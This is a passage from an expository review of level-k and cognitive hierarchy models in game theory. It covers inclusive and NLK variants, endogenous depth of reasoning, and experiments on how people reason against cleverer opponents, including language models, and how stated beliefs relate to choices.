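Koriyama and Ozkes (2020), in *Inclusive Cognitive Hierarchy*, raise the ceiling by one level. A player at level k in their model believes that opponents are spread over levels 0 to k in their true relative proportions:

gₖ(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k)], for h = 0, 1, …, k

The only addition to the formula of Camerer and colleagues is f(k), the share of people at her own level. She still gives no weight to anyone above her. Koriyama and Ozkes call this belief "weak overconfidence" and that of ordinary level-k players "strong overconfidence".

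If the average level is 1.5, a level-1 player in a large guessing game thinks that 40 percent of the others choose at random and 60 percent reason as far as she does. Her guess x solves x = (2/3)(0.4 × 50 + 0.6x), which gives 22.2. The calculation continues in the table.

| Level | Cognitive hierarchy: guess | Share of people she rules out | Inclusive version: guess | Share of people she rules out |
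|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 78% | 22.2 | 44% |
| 2 | 26.7 | 44% | 19.3 | 19% |
| 3 | 23.9 | 19% | 18.4 | 7% |
| 4 | 22.8 | 7% | 18.1 | 2% |

If everyone follows the inclusive version, the winning number is 18.0. A level-2 player then misses it by 1.4, compared with 4.3 in the ordinary cognitive hierarchy.

Koriyama and Ozkes fitted three models to seven sets of guessing-game data. For each model, they chose the average level that reproduced the average guess, then compared the predicted spread of guesses with the actual spread. The inclusive version came closest in all seven. Among 7,893 newspaper readers, for example, the standard deviation was 20.2, and the models gave 14.3 (inclusive), 12.1 (classic) and 7.7 (cognitive hierarchy). This is weak evidence that people believe some others reason as far as they do, because most of the inclusive version's extra spread comes from additional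 level-0 players. It fits the newspaper average with 16 percent of readers at level 0, compared with 9 and 4 percent in the other two models.

The change matters far more in games where a player has to offset what everyone else does. Suppose that 11 people each choose a positive or negative number and everyone loses the square of the total. In the symmetric equilibrium, everyone chooses 0. If level-0 players choose 1 on average, a level-1 player expects the other ten to add up to 10 and chooses −10. A classic level-2 player chooses 100 and a level-3 player −1,000. With cognitive hierarchy beliefs, they choose 56 and −135, so choices still get further from 0 with each level. An inclusive level-1 player expects 60 percent of the others to make the same correction as she does, so she chooses only −0.57. An inclusive level-2 player chooses −0.10.

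Koriyama and Ozkes prove that in games of this kind, choices in the classic model and the cognitive hierarchy move away from equilibrium without bound as the group grows. Inclusive players from level 2 upward approach the equilibrium. Their examples include competing firms choosing how much to produce and juries deciding by majority vote. In a jury of 19 whose level-0 members lean heavily toward one verdict, an ordinary level-1 juror votes for the other verdict whatever the evidence, while an inclusive level-2 juror votes almost exactly as in equilibrium.

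They also had 140 people vote in groups of 5, 9 or 19, and they conclude that hierarchical models cannot explain the votes well unless players consider that others may reason as far as they do. In a questionnaire afterwards, 96 percent said they had considered this at least sometimes, though they were not rewarded for answering carefully.

### Equals in any proportion

Inclusive players know the true ratio of their equals to the people below them. Levin and Zhang (2022), in *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium*, drop that requirement. In their NLK model, a player believes that each opponent is at level 0 with probability λ and is another NLK player with probability 1−λ, and she may be wrong about λ.

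Take a large group in the two-thirds game, with a level-0 average of 50. An NLK player expects an average of 50λ + (1−λ)x, where x is the number that she and her equals write. Her guess therefore solves

x = (2/3)(50λ + (1−λ)x), which gives x = 100λ / (1 + 2λ)

| λ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 33.3 | 30 | 25 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 0 |

At λ = 1 she is an ordinary level-1 player, and at λ = 0 she plays the Nash equilibrium. At λ = 0.4 she guesses 22.2, the same as a classic level-2 player, so we cannot tell from this guess alone whether a player thinks others reason as far as she does. Levin and Zhang also define higher types, who expect a mixture of their own type and the type just below. With λ = 0.5, the guess halves with each higher type, from 25 to 12.5 to 6.25.

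The solution is more complicated in small groups. If all three players in a group write 25, the target is 16.7, and any one of them could win outright instead of sharing the prize by writing slightly less. Levin and Zhang show that for λ strictly between 0 and 1, a three-person game with a single winner has no solution in which NLK players all write the same positive number, unless the rules restrict guesses to whole numbers. Without that restriction, NLK players have to choose at random from a range, and Levin and Zhang call computing the probabilities "a computational nightmare".

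In games with several moves, NLK players update λ by Bayes' rule. Levin and Zhang study a six-move centipede game in which the pot doubles with each pass and the player who takes gets 80 percent of it. Suppose Ann thinks that an equal would take at the next move. If Ben passes instead, she can take a pot four times as large as the current one, so passing is better for her than taking only if the probability that he passes is above one in seven. A random player passes half the time, so she must put the probability that Ben is random above two in seven.

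But if all NLK players took early, one who passed would look like a random player, and her opponent would start passing too. Each therefore has a reason to imitate a random player sometimes, and for many values of λ, NLK players pass with fixed probabilities in the solution. An NLK player knows that a pass may be a bluff, which the competitors in the chain-store game never suspected.

### How well NLK fits

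Levin and Zhang compared NLK with other models on data from five published papers. One covers the money-request game of Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein, in which two players each ask for an amount from $11 to $20. Each player receives the amount she asks for, plus an extra $20 if it is exactly one dollar less than the other player's. Levels 1, 2 and 3 ask for $19, $18 and $17. Two other papers study centipede games played by students or chess players. A fourth studies an auction for a prize worth the sum of the two bidders' private signals.

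The table gives each model's prediction error, with smaller numbers better. The units differ between games, so the comparison works only along each row.

| Data | Best λ | NLK | Best single level | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money-request game | 0.66 | 28.4 | 580.2 | 137.2 |
| Centipede: two students | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Centipede: student moves first, then chess player | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
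| Centipede: chess player moves first, then student | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Centipede: two chess players | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Centipede: chess players, field experiment | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Auction: inexperienced bidders | 1 | 2.09 | 2.09 | 2.90 |
| Auction: experienced bidders | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.17 |

A single-level model is easy to beat because it assigns everyone the same level. A mixture of levels 1 to 3 fits much better, though it has two adjustable shares and NLK has only λ. In the money-request game the mixture's error is 35.9, still worse than NLK's, but it fits better than NLK once Levin and Zhang allow for mistakes that depend on payoffs. It also fits better for pairs of students and in the field experiment.

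The fifth data set is the first round of Gill and Prowse's three-person guessing game, where students guessed about 43 on average. A level-1 player guesses 28.6 in that game, and Levin and Zhang expect NLK players to guess no higher than that. They do not say which model does best. NLK also cannot explain overbidding in second-price auctions where each bidder knows what the prize is worth to her.

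Some estimates of λ look like measures of real beliefs. In the laboratory centipede games, λ is highest between students and lowest between chess players, and in the auction it falls with experience. But the estimate for chess players is 0.5 in the field experiment and 0 when they play each other in the laboratory. Levin and Zhang attribute such differences to different beliefs. This is possible, but they have no separate measure of those beliefs. In the money-request game, the best-fitting λ also rises from 0.66 to 0.85 when they change how the model treats mistakes. It is safer to regard λ as a number that helps the model fit. In a harder test, a 2020 tournament experiment by Tobias Brünner, NLK predicted new data better than the alternatives he considered.

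### Players who allow for equilibrium or know what everyone does

Stahl and Wilson's worldly player allows that some opponents play the equilibrium, as if they could reason without limit. If she expected the guessing game to have equal numbers of equilibrium players, who write 0, and level-1 players, who write 33.3 on average, she would expect an average of 16.7 and write two-thirds of that, 11.1. She does not allow for other worldly players, so once the mixture is known, the analyst can calculate her choice without solving for a fixed point.

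Worldly players made up 45 percent of the subjects whom Stahl and Wilson could classify with confidence in 1995. Crawford and colleagues suspect overfitting because Stahl and Wilson estimated the worldly player's mixture from the subjects' own choices. A worldly subject would therefore have to understand the other subjects as well as Stahl and Wilson did with all the data.

Stahl and Wilson also looked for a rational-expectations type, who best responds to the choice frequencies that the whole model predicts, but they found nobody of this type. Those frequencies include the choices of players at her own level and above, so she places no upper limit on how far others reason.

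In 2001, Miguel Costa-Gomes, Vincent Crawford and Bruno Broseta tested for a similar type, called Sophisticated, in 18 two-person games. A Sophisticated player best responds to the actual frequencies of potential opponents' choices. The analyst takes these frequencies from the data and so doesn't have to solve for a fixed point, but the definition assumes that the player knows them, which nobody does in a new game. Crawford and colleagues conclude from this experiment and the later one with 88 subjects that few people, if any, are Sophisticated. The later experiment also tested for the type, and none of the 43 subjects who closely followed one rule were Sophisticated.

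Nagel's game could not distinguish such players from level-2 players, because the best guess fell inside the band for level 2. The experiments with many games can, and their results suggest that very few people predict others' choices accurately. A person can still believe that others reason as far as she does and be wrong about what they will choose.

### Opponents who reason further

*Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2016), by Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta, distinguishes between what a player can work out and what she believes about her opponent. Each step of reasoning has a value, which depends on the stakes, and a cost, which depends on the player and the kind of game. She stops before the first step k whose cost c(k) exceeds its value v(k).

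If each step of reasoning is worth $1 to her and the first four cost 20 cents, 50 cents, 90 cents and $1.40, she stops after three. If higher stakes raised the value of each step to $1.50, she would also take the fourth. Capacity in this model therefore depends on the stakes and is not a fixed trait.

Her capacity sets only an upper limit on the level she plays. Her level also depends on how far she expects her opponents to reason, given her view of their costs. She plays one level above them if she expects them to act at a level below her capacity, and at her capacity if she thinks they match or exceed it. If her capacity is 3, she guesses as follows in the two-thirds game.

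| Level at which she thinks the others act | Level she plays | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 22.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 14.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 14.8 |
| 6 | 3 | 14.8 |

The classic model does not include the last two rows. In them, she can believe that her opponents reason more deeply than she does, like the weak chess player who knows that her opponent sees further ahead. But this belief does not help her predict what they will do. She guesses 14.8 because her reasoning stops there, although that would be the best guess only if the others were at level 2. As Levin and Zhang point out, she therefore responds to deeper opponents as if they were one level below her. This means we can't tell from a guess of 14.8 whether she thinks her opponents reason less deeply than she does or more deeply.

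Her beliefs about what opponents think of her can matter more. Suppose she regards Ben as much cleverer than she is but believes he thinks she picks at random. She then expects him to play level 1 and write 33.3, so she plays level 2 and writes 22.2. His ability doesn't affect her choice, because she believes he sees no need to use it.

Unlike Liu and Ziegler, Alaoui and Penta let a player believe that others reason as far as she does. They need no fixed point for this, because a player stops reasoning when she reaches her limit. The drawback is that they specify little about how a player should respond to an opponent whose reasoning she cannot follow.

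### Beliefs that become vaguer

Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt proposed *noisy introspection* in 2004, a model without levels. A player thinks about what others will do, what they think others will do, and so on. Each further layer is harder to imagine, so the model adds more noise at each one until the belief is no better than random choice. Goeree and Louis write in *M Equilibrium* (2018) that, unlike those in level-k models, these beliefs are not "downward looking".

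A simplified version for the guessing game shows how this works. Suppose a player thinks that 25 percent of the others pick at random and the rest respond to what they expect. She thinks that those people expect 50 percent to pick at random, that the next layer expects 75 percent, and that the layer after that expects everyone to. The calculation starts from the most distant layer, with an average of 50. The averages at the nearer layers are then 45.8, 40.3 and 32.6, so she writes two thirds of 32.6, or 21.8. (In the actual model, people make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones.)

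If 25 percent of choices were random at every layer, the chain of reasoning would never end and she would have to find a fixed point, which gives a guess of 16.7. Constant noise in the full model similarly leads to quantal response equilibrium. If she thought everyone picked at random, she would be a level-1 player and guess 33.3. Noisy introspection covers the cases in between, and because its noise increases from layer to layer, she doesn't need to find a fixed point.

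She treats her opponents' choices as noisier than her own, though she does not rank herself above them. This could reflect a low opinion of them or just the difficulty of knowing what other people think, and the model does not distinguish the two. Crawford and colleagues consider it less demanding than quantal response equilibrium but more demanding than level-k, because players need more rounds of best response and have to respond to noise in each. They also note that researchers have seldom applied it.

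Goeree and Louis go further and use no levels or layers. In an M equilibrium, players choose better actions more often, and they may hold any beliefs that rank the actions in the same order as the actual choices do. They can therefore disagree with one another and be wrong about the exact probabilities. The model predicts a range of behaviour instead of a single point, and in some games the range is wide. *S Equilibrium* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023) introduces a related model with an adjustable range. In the paper's experiments, ranges covering 5 percent of all possible behaviour contained 58 percent of the observed choices.

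### Is the fixed point too much to ask?

Crawford and colleagues object to models in which a player can believe that others reason as far as she does, because these models bring back fixed-point reasoning. They think people depart from equilibrium mainly because such reasoning is difficult. Requiring beliefs to be correct as well would lead back to equilibrium, which they call "empirically a dead end".

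Levin and Zhang's model avoids the dead end because λ can be wrong. They also cite psychological research on the false consensus effect, the tendency to overestimate how many people are like oneself, though they acknowledge that other studies found no bias or the opposite one. The research they cite supports the idea that people think about their equals, but it does not show that people can solve the resulting equation. Goeree and Louis raise the same problem for quantal response equilibrium, where players prone to mistakes would have to solve equations that even a perfectly rational player could only approximate.

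The problem is more serious in some games than in others. In a large guessing game, an NLK player with λ = 0.5 can find her guess without algebra. She first supposes that her equals write 50, which makes her own best guess 33.3. If her equals write 33.3 too, her best guess is 27.8, and further rounds give 25.9 and 25.3. Each round removes two thirds of the remaining distance to the solution, 25, so she is within 1 of it after three rounds. This takes about as much work as reaching level 3.

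The same procedure fails in the game where 11 people try to make their numbers cancel out. An inclusive level-1 player who supposes that her equals choose 1 gets −10, then 56, then −340, moving further from the solution of −0.57 each time. To find it, she would have to see that she and her equals will all correct at once, and solve directly for the size of the correction. Koriyama and Ozkes give conditions under which exactly one solution exists, and this game meets the main one, but that solution can still be hard to find. Inclusive beliefs therefore improve the model's predictions most in the kind of game where people are least likely to reach the solution step by step.

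Some games, like the one with two drivers on a narrow road, have several solutions. Levin and Zhang use a Hawk–Dove game where a Hawk earns 70 against a Dove and 0 against another Hawk, while a Dove earns 20 against a Hawk and 30 against another Dove. If λ is above two thirds, all NLK players choose Hawk. At λ = 0.5 there are three solutions. Ann can choose Hawk and Ben Dove, Ann can choose Dove and Ben Hawk, or each can choose Hawk with probability five sixths. The classic model gives a single answer here, with Hawk at odd levels and Dove at even ones. However, two players at the same level then make the same choice, and both regret it.

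The data do not settle the dispute. Camerer and colleagues found that letting players believe that some others reason as far as they do made their model fit worse in five data sets, while Levin and Zhang, and Koriyama and Ozkes, report better fits in most of theirs. All of them tested this belief together with the assumption that players work out its consequences exactly, but a person can hold the belief and stop early. Someone who thinks that half of the others reason as she does, and who stops after two rounds of reasoning, guesses 27.8. That number falls between Nagel's bands for levels 1 and 2, and an analyst who considered only whole levels would probably treat it as a mistake.

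## Do people reason further when they face a more sophisticated opponent?

Some people do. In two experiments with guessing games, between 40 and 50 percent of subjects chose lower numbers when they had reason to think their opponents were cleverer. Many of the others responded erratically or not at all, and some who did respond jumped straight to the equilibrium instead of moving up a level.

### What a change of opponent can show

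Experimenters vary the opponent's sophistication to separate a player's capacity, meaning how far she can reason, from the level her choice displays. A player who stops at level 2 may be unable to reason further, or she may expect little of others. A more sophisticated opponent should change her choice only in the second case.

The table shows four people who would all write 22.2 in the two-thirds game against their classmates. An experimenter then tells them they will face experts instead.

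| | Capacity | What she thinks of the experts | Guess against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | They act at level 3 | 22.2 |
| Beth | 4 | They act at level 3 | 9.9 |
| Clara | 4 | They act like her classmates | 22.2 |
| Dora | 4 | She cannot predict them at all | 33.3 |

Beth's lower guess shows that she had not reached her limit before. An unchanged guess doesn't show whether a player has reached her limit, since Ann and Clara both stay at 22.2 and only Ann has reached hers. Dora, the kind of player Halevy and colleagues want to identify, appears to reason less against experts.

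Beth's response also fits the naivety of level-k models. She moves from level 2 to level 4, but each guess is still the best reply to opponents one level below her. Only someone who writes 0 because she expects the experts to write 0 would clearly break this pattern, since no finite level leads to that guess in a large group.

### Graduate students and computers

In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) had 275 first-year students at New York University play the two-thirds game once, in groups of eight, for a prize of $10. Some played against one another, and some played against seven computers that they knew would choose at random. Each of the rest took the place of one of eight economics graduate students who had played among themselves a few days earlier, so these students did not have to consider what the graduates thought of undergraduates.

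| | Against one another | Against graduates | Against computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 91 | 99 | 85 |
| Average guess | 35.1 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| Near level 1 (30 to 37) | 25% | 20% | 49% |
| Near level 2 (20 to 25) | 18% | 20% | – |
| Near level 3 (13 to 16) | 8% | 5% | – |
| Below 1 | 0% | 10% | – |

Students guessed lower against the graduates, but the evidence is not overwhelming. The comparison with the first group gives a p-value of 0.078 for all students and 0.032 for only those whose guesses put them at level 1 or above. The second test selects students by the same choices it is studying.

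Not all students moved up a level or two. To make predictions, Agranov and colleagues assume that a student regards the graduates as one level above herself. A level-1 student would then expect the graduates to guess 22.2 and would guess 14.8 herself, and a level-2 student would guess 9.9. If every strategic student had reasoned this way, few guesses would have remained near 33 or 22, yet 40 percent did.

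The clearest change is that 10 percent of the students facing graduates wrote a number below 1, which nobody did against fellow students. Without them, the average against graduates would have been about 31.8, so they account for roughly half of the difference between the averages. They seem to have found the equilibrium and expected the graduates to play it. If so, similar students in the first group wrote higher numbers because of what they expected from their classmates, not because they could reason no further. But the instructions also mentioned that the graduates had training in such games, which may have suggested to some students that the game had a solution worth looking for.

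Another 54 students, at the University of British Columbia, each made eight guesses on one sheet, one for each number of graduate opponents from zero to seven, with computers filling the remaining places. As the number of graduates rose, about 43 percent of the students lowered their guess at least once and never raised it. Another 44 percent raised their guess at some points and lowered it at others. The table gives both groups' average guesses for five of the eight mixes of opponents.

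| Graduates among the seven opponents | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students whose guesses fell | 34.3 | 31.3 | 26.8 | 21.7 | 16.2 |
| Students whose guesses went up and down | 46.4 | 42.9 | 43.6 | 46.8 | 45.4 |

The guesses in the first row necessarily fall, because Agranov and colleagues sorted students by whether their guesses fell. The evidence is the number of such students, since eight different numbers picked at random come out in descending order about once in 40,000 tries. The orderly layout of the sheet may have encouraged some students to give orderly answers, although almost half did not.

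A guess of 16.2 is the best reply to an expected average of about 24, so these students seem to have expected the graduates to act at roughly level 2. (The paper also gives 14.8 as the guess they expected from a graduate, which does not fit the averages.) The same students looked like level-1 players against computers and level-3 players against graduates.

Half of the students who faced only computers missed the range from 30 to 37, even though they knew exactly how their opponents would choose, so beliefs about opponents cannot explain the mistake. Agranov and colleagues conclude that only about half of their subjects can manage one step of reasoning. This figure probably reflects the ten-minute classroom exercise as much as people's capacity. In a laboratory experiment with an on-screen calculator, described next, 82 percent of subjects gave the best reply when they could see the numbers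 of eight opponents.

### Language models as opponents

In 2024, Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play the two-thirds game in groups of three for a prize of £3 (*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, 2025). The students played first against two other students and later against two large language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2.

The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by 18.2 on average, and 38 percent guessed higher, by 7.3. As with the graduates, part of the change came from students switching to the equilibrium guess of 0, which rose from 4 to 15 percent of guesses. Without the zeros, the averages were 30.5 against people and 27.2 against the models.

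The students always faced the models last, after more time to think about the game. In one session, the game against people was also the first task. Without that session, the difference in averages shrinks to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.153).

Barak and Costa-Gomes asked the students to explain their choices. Of the 11 who guessed 0 against the models, six mentioned the models' ability to reason. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize. So a lower guess doesn't necessarily mean that a player expects her opponent to reason more deeply.

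Those who expected the models to play the equilibrium were wrong, since both models, long since superseded, chose 50, but this mistake did not stop them from winning. If two members of a group of three write 50, the third wins with any lower number. If the third guesses 0, for instance, the target is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50.

### Opponents with high and low test scores

Both experiments used the same game. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, tested whether people respond to their opponents in other games and whether their levels carry over from one game to the next. Their 116 subjects at Ohio State University first took five short tests, including an IQ test and a memory test. They then played ten two-person games, each against three opponents: a random participant, the participant with the highest total test score and the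 one with the lowest.

Four of the games were "undercutting games". In one of these, each player picks a number from 1 to 7. If her opponent picks 4 or less, a player wins $10 from him by picking exactly one less. If he picks more than 4, she wins the $10 by picking 4. Level 1 picks 4, level 2 picks 3, level 3 picks 2 and higher levels pick 1, which is also the equilibrium choice. The other six were guessing games with different ranges and targets for the two players.

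Georganas and colleagues found that subjects in the undercutting games reasoned further against the highest scorer than against the lowest (p = 0.039), though how far they reasoned against either did not differ significantly from how far they reasoned against the random opponent. In the guessing games, they found no significant difference in depth of reasoning between any two opponents.

The second result is weak evidence that people had reached their capacity, because levels in the guessing games were so uninformative. The table shows how often a subject had the same level in two different games. The last column compares a subject's overall level in one kind of game with her overall level in the other.

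| | Two undercutting games | Two guessing games | One kind against the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same level | 57.6% | 34.7% | 27.3% |
| Expected if levels were random | 26.3% | 31.1% | 29.4% |

If a person's estimated level changes almost at random from one guessing game to the next, it is hard to detect the effect of a change of opponent. In the guessing games run by Georganas and colleagues, only 14 percent of guesses matched the exact prediction of any level from 1 to 3 or of the equilibrium, compared with 49 percent in an earlier experiment by Costa-Gomes and Crawford with the same kind of game. Subjects in the earlier experiment had to pass a test on best responses before they could take part, and Georganas and colleagues suspect that such training prompts people to use level-k reasoning. They also changed the payoffs of one guessing game so that one choice was best whatever the opponent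 did. Very few people found it, and beliefs about the opponent cannot explain why.

The undercutting games gave a null result. Among subjects at levels 1 to 3, those at lower levels were more likely to keep the same level against all three opponents, as one would expect if some of them had reached their capacity. But subjects who played the equilibrium were the most likely to do so. They kept picking 1 even against the lowest scorer, although 1 earns nothing against a level-1 player. They could clearly reason far enough to do better, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain why they didn't adjust. Georganas and colleagues suggest that they were following a fixed rule.

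Test scores did not predict who would respond to a stronger opponent. They also predicted the levels people played poorly, so a subject who ignored her opponent's score was not necessarily making a mistake.

### Changing the stakes and teaching the game

In an early version of *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2014) varied the payoffs, the opponents, and what subjects believed about their opponents' beliefs. They used a version of the money-request game, played for tokens, in which a player gets a bonus of 20 or more for asking for exactly one less than the opponent, and both players get 10 extra if they ask for the same amount. The reward for a tie makes it easier to infer a player's level from their request, because the best reply to 11 is then 11 and each request from 12 to 19 belongs to a single level. Without that reward, the best reply to 11 is 20, so the choices repeat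 and a request for 19 could come from level 1 or level 11.

Subjects changed levels with their beliefs about opponents, and also reasoned further when the bonus was larger. But when the bonus is larger for both players, Ann might reason further either because she thinks harder herself or because she expects Ben to think harder.

Alaoui and colleagues separate these effects by raising only Ann's stakes and matching her with a choice Ben made in a low-stakes game against someone else. Ben's choice cannot be a response to Ann's higher stakes, so any change in her choice should come from her own reasoning.

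Higher stakes can also change Ann's choice without any further reasoning. Suppose she thinks Ben will ask for 18 with probability 53 percent and for 20 with probability 47 percent. With a bonus of 20, she expects 28.4 tokens from asking for 19 and 27.6 from asking for 17. With a bonus of 80, she expects 56.6 from asking for 19 and 59.4 from asking for 17. She would move from a level-1 choice to a level-3 choice even though her beliefs about Ben had not changed.

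Alaoui and colleagues also developed a more direct test of capacity. They let Ann play, then teach her about best responses and repeated reasoning, without telling her how people usually behave. She then plays again against people who have had no lesson. If she asked for 17 because she expected 18 from her opponent, the lesson gives her no reason to change. If she now asks for less, the lesson has probably taught her something she could not work out alone. (She might also think that the experimenter wants her to use what she has learned.)

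Alaoui and colleagues applied both methods to 180 students in Barcelona. For a large share of the students, their own capacity limited how far they reasoned when they faced opponents they regarded as more sophisticated. Many also took into account how much their opponents stood to gain from thinking. A person can therefore stop reasoning because of her beliefs when she faces a weak opponent and because of her capacity when she faces a strong one, so Alaoui and colleagues warn against attributing levels to either cause alone.

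### Making the opponent's reasoning unnecessary

Telling Ann that Ben is clever can change how far she reasons only if she believes it and understands what it implies. *Does level-k behavior imply level-k thinking?* (Jin, 2021) avoids this problem by changing the order of moves. Jin's 2018 working paper of the same title describes the method in detail.

The experiment uses ring games, in which each player's payoff depends on her own action and the next player's. The table shows the payoffs for Ben and his neighbour Carol in one of Jin's rings. Carol has one action that is best for her whatever anyone else does.

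| Own action | Ben's payoff if Carol plays A, B, C | Ann's payoff if Ben plays A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 18, 36 | 20, 10, 26 |
| B | 28, 32, 6 | 34, 8, 14 |
| C | 16, 40, 8 | 16, 32, 10 |

In one version, Carol's best action is B, so Ben should play C and Ann should play A. In the other, Carol's best action is C, so Ben should play A and Ann should play B. Someone who does not reason all the way to Carol has no reason to choose differently in the two versions.

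Suppose first that everyone moves at once. A level-2 Ann thinks that Ben is at level 1, so she thinks he expects Carol to choose at random and will play B. Ann therefore plays C in both versions. She may do this because she cannot follow the reasoning as far as Carol, or because she thinks Ben won't.

In the second version, Ben sees Carol's action before he moves, so he no longer has to reason about her and can just pick the largest number in a column. A level-2 Ann already believes that Carol and Ben can each reason one step, so her beliefs now lead her to the right answer. If she plays the same action in both versions, Jin concludes that she has reached her reasoning capacity.

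In either version, the right action is her best choice as long as she thinks Ben has at least a 58 percent chance of doing what he should, so small doubts about the others would not justify choosing differently. About 95 percent of subjects who moved second did what they should.

Jin ran the experiment with 184 students at Berkeley, in rings of four, and could classify 179 of them. The table shows the results for the students who had appeared to reason at level 2 or 3 when everyone moved at once.

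| Level displayed | Subjects | At capacity | Held back by belief | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 21 | 21 | 8 |
| 3 | 39 | 20 | 15 | 4 |

Of the 89, 41 had reached their capacity and 36 had not. Jin writes that more than half were at capacity, which is true if you leave out the last column. At level 2, those held back by belief did much better than those at capacity on a short test of whether people check their first intuition, but at level 3 the two groups had similar scores.

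These shares may be too low, because some people may find it easier to reason about moves made in turn, in which case Jin has missed people who were at capacity in the simultaneous games. They may instead be too high, because subjects made 24 decisions, with only 60 seconds for most of them, and some who failed might have succeeded with more time or a larger reward.

For the 41 people at capacity, the level they displayed does not show how they see their opponents, because Jin's definition allows them to believe that others reason further than they do. The 36 limited by their beliefs are closer to the player that level-k models describe, since they could have gone a step further but did not expect Ben to.

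*Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, by Amanda Friedenberg, Willemien Kets and Terri Kneeland, gives belief a larger role. Their experiment suggests that at least 60 percent of subjects depart from full reasoning about rationality for reasons other than limited ability. This figure is not directly comparable with Jin's because the two studies define ability differently. Alaoui and colleagues explain that Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland count a player as reasoning about a payoff if she responds to it in any way, even irrationally. If Ann changes her action when Carol's payoffs change but picks the wrong action, she shows ability by this definition but fails Jin's test.

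Experimenters can also remove doubts about an opponent's rationality by having subjects play against a computer that they are told is fully rational. A subject who believes this has no reason to expect low-level reasoning from the computer, so a choice away from equilibrium points to a limit in her own reasoning. Some experimenters now use such opponents in both ring games and guessing games.

### Caution as a rival explanation

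People may also display low levels of reasoning because of ambiguity aversion, a preference for options whose probabilities are known. Cooper, Fatas, Morales and Qi (2024), cited by Liu and Ziegler, propose this explanation.

The original money-request game, with no reward for ties, shows how this could work. Asking for $20 guarantees $20. Suppose Ann thinks the probability that her opponent will ask for $19 is between 5 and 60 percent, but has no idea where in that range. Asking for $18 is then worth between $19 and $30 to her. If she judges it by the worst case, she asks for $20 instead. An analyst might put her at level 0, although she has thought two steps ahead and does not assume that her opponent reasons less than she does.

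Caution and low expectations can lead to opposite responses to an expert. If Ann asks for a high amount because she expects little of others, she should ask for less when she faces an expert. If she asks for it out of caution, she has more reason to take the $20 against an expert she finds even harder to predict. In the two-thirds game no number is safe, so this kind of caution cannot easily explain why people write 33 or 22.

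Ambiguity aversion also complicates the test in which subjects receive a lesson. If the lesson makes Ann more confident about what her opponent will do, she may ask for $18 instead of $20. The experimenter would conclude that she had been reasoning at her capacity before the lesson, when she had only been unsure what her opponent would do.

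## What do people believe about how far others reason?

When experimenters ask people what they expect others to do, many answers look like the beliefs of level-1 or level-2 players. But people often choose actions that do not fit their own answers, and a forecast of someone's action does not show how far the forecaster thinks that person reasons. In the experiment that comes closest to testing the level-k hierarchy of beliefs, about half of choices do not fit the hierarchy.

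### What a choice leaves open

A player who writes 22.2 in the two-thirds game need not be at level 2. She may think that two thirds of the others will pick at random and that the rest will work out the equilibrium and write 0. She then expects an average of 33.3, as a level-2 player does, but she believes that a third of the others reason beyond level 1, which a level-2 player rules out.

Asking how she expects the guesses to be spread would distinguish her from a level-2 player, but asking for the average she expects would not. Even a full forecast would not show why a player expects those guesses. If Ann is sure that Ben will write 33.3, she may think he can manage only one step of reasoning, or she may think he could go much further but doesn't expect his group to reason much.

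Most experiments ask participants only to forecast others' actions. They usually pay for accuracy with a quadratic scoring rule, which deducts money according to the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happens. Under this rule, a person maximizes her average earnings by stating her true belief.

### Stated beliefs in one-shot games

In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had subjects play 14 two-person games with three actions each and state how likely their opponents were to choose each action. Subjects' stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their actions. The working-paper version reports that subjects failed to best respond to their stated beliefs in almost half of the games. They seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's payoffs when predicting his action than when choosing their own.

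A subject might say that Ben will probably choose his level-1 action, but then play as if she expected him to choose at random. An analyst who saw only her action would classify her as level 1 and conclude, contrary to her stated belief, that she thinks Ben does not reason at all.

Random error alone does not seem to explain the mismatch, because Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker still rejected consistency in a statistical model that allowed for noisy decisions. Stating beliefs also had little effect on the actions people chose afterwards. The question may have prompted subjects to think harder about their opponents, but if so, they mostly did not act on that thinking.

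How often people best respond to their stated beliefs varies between experiments. In games with three actions, someone who chose at random would do so about a third of the time. Rey Biel (2004), in *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, found a rate of 73 percent in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, led subjects through a structured deliberation before they chose, and still only just over half of the choices fitted the subjects' stated values and beliefs. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, set out to test whether people may fail to best respond because they are unsure of their own beliefs. Someone who forms a new impression of her opponent each time she thinks about him could act on one impression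 and report another.

### Which levels do the forecasts resemble?

In *Beliefs and (In)Stability in Normal-Form Games*, Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann (2013) recruited 90 students in Paris to play 12 games with three actions each. Those who came on both days saw every game four times, sometimes with the rows and columns rearranged, and got no feedback until the end. Each time, they stated a belief and chose an action. The table covers the cases in which levels 1 and 2 call for different actions.

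| Action | Average probability subjects gave to the opponent choosing it | How often subjects chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 action | 44.2% | 52.4% |
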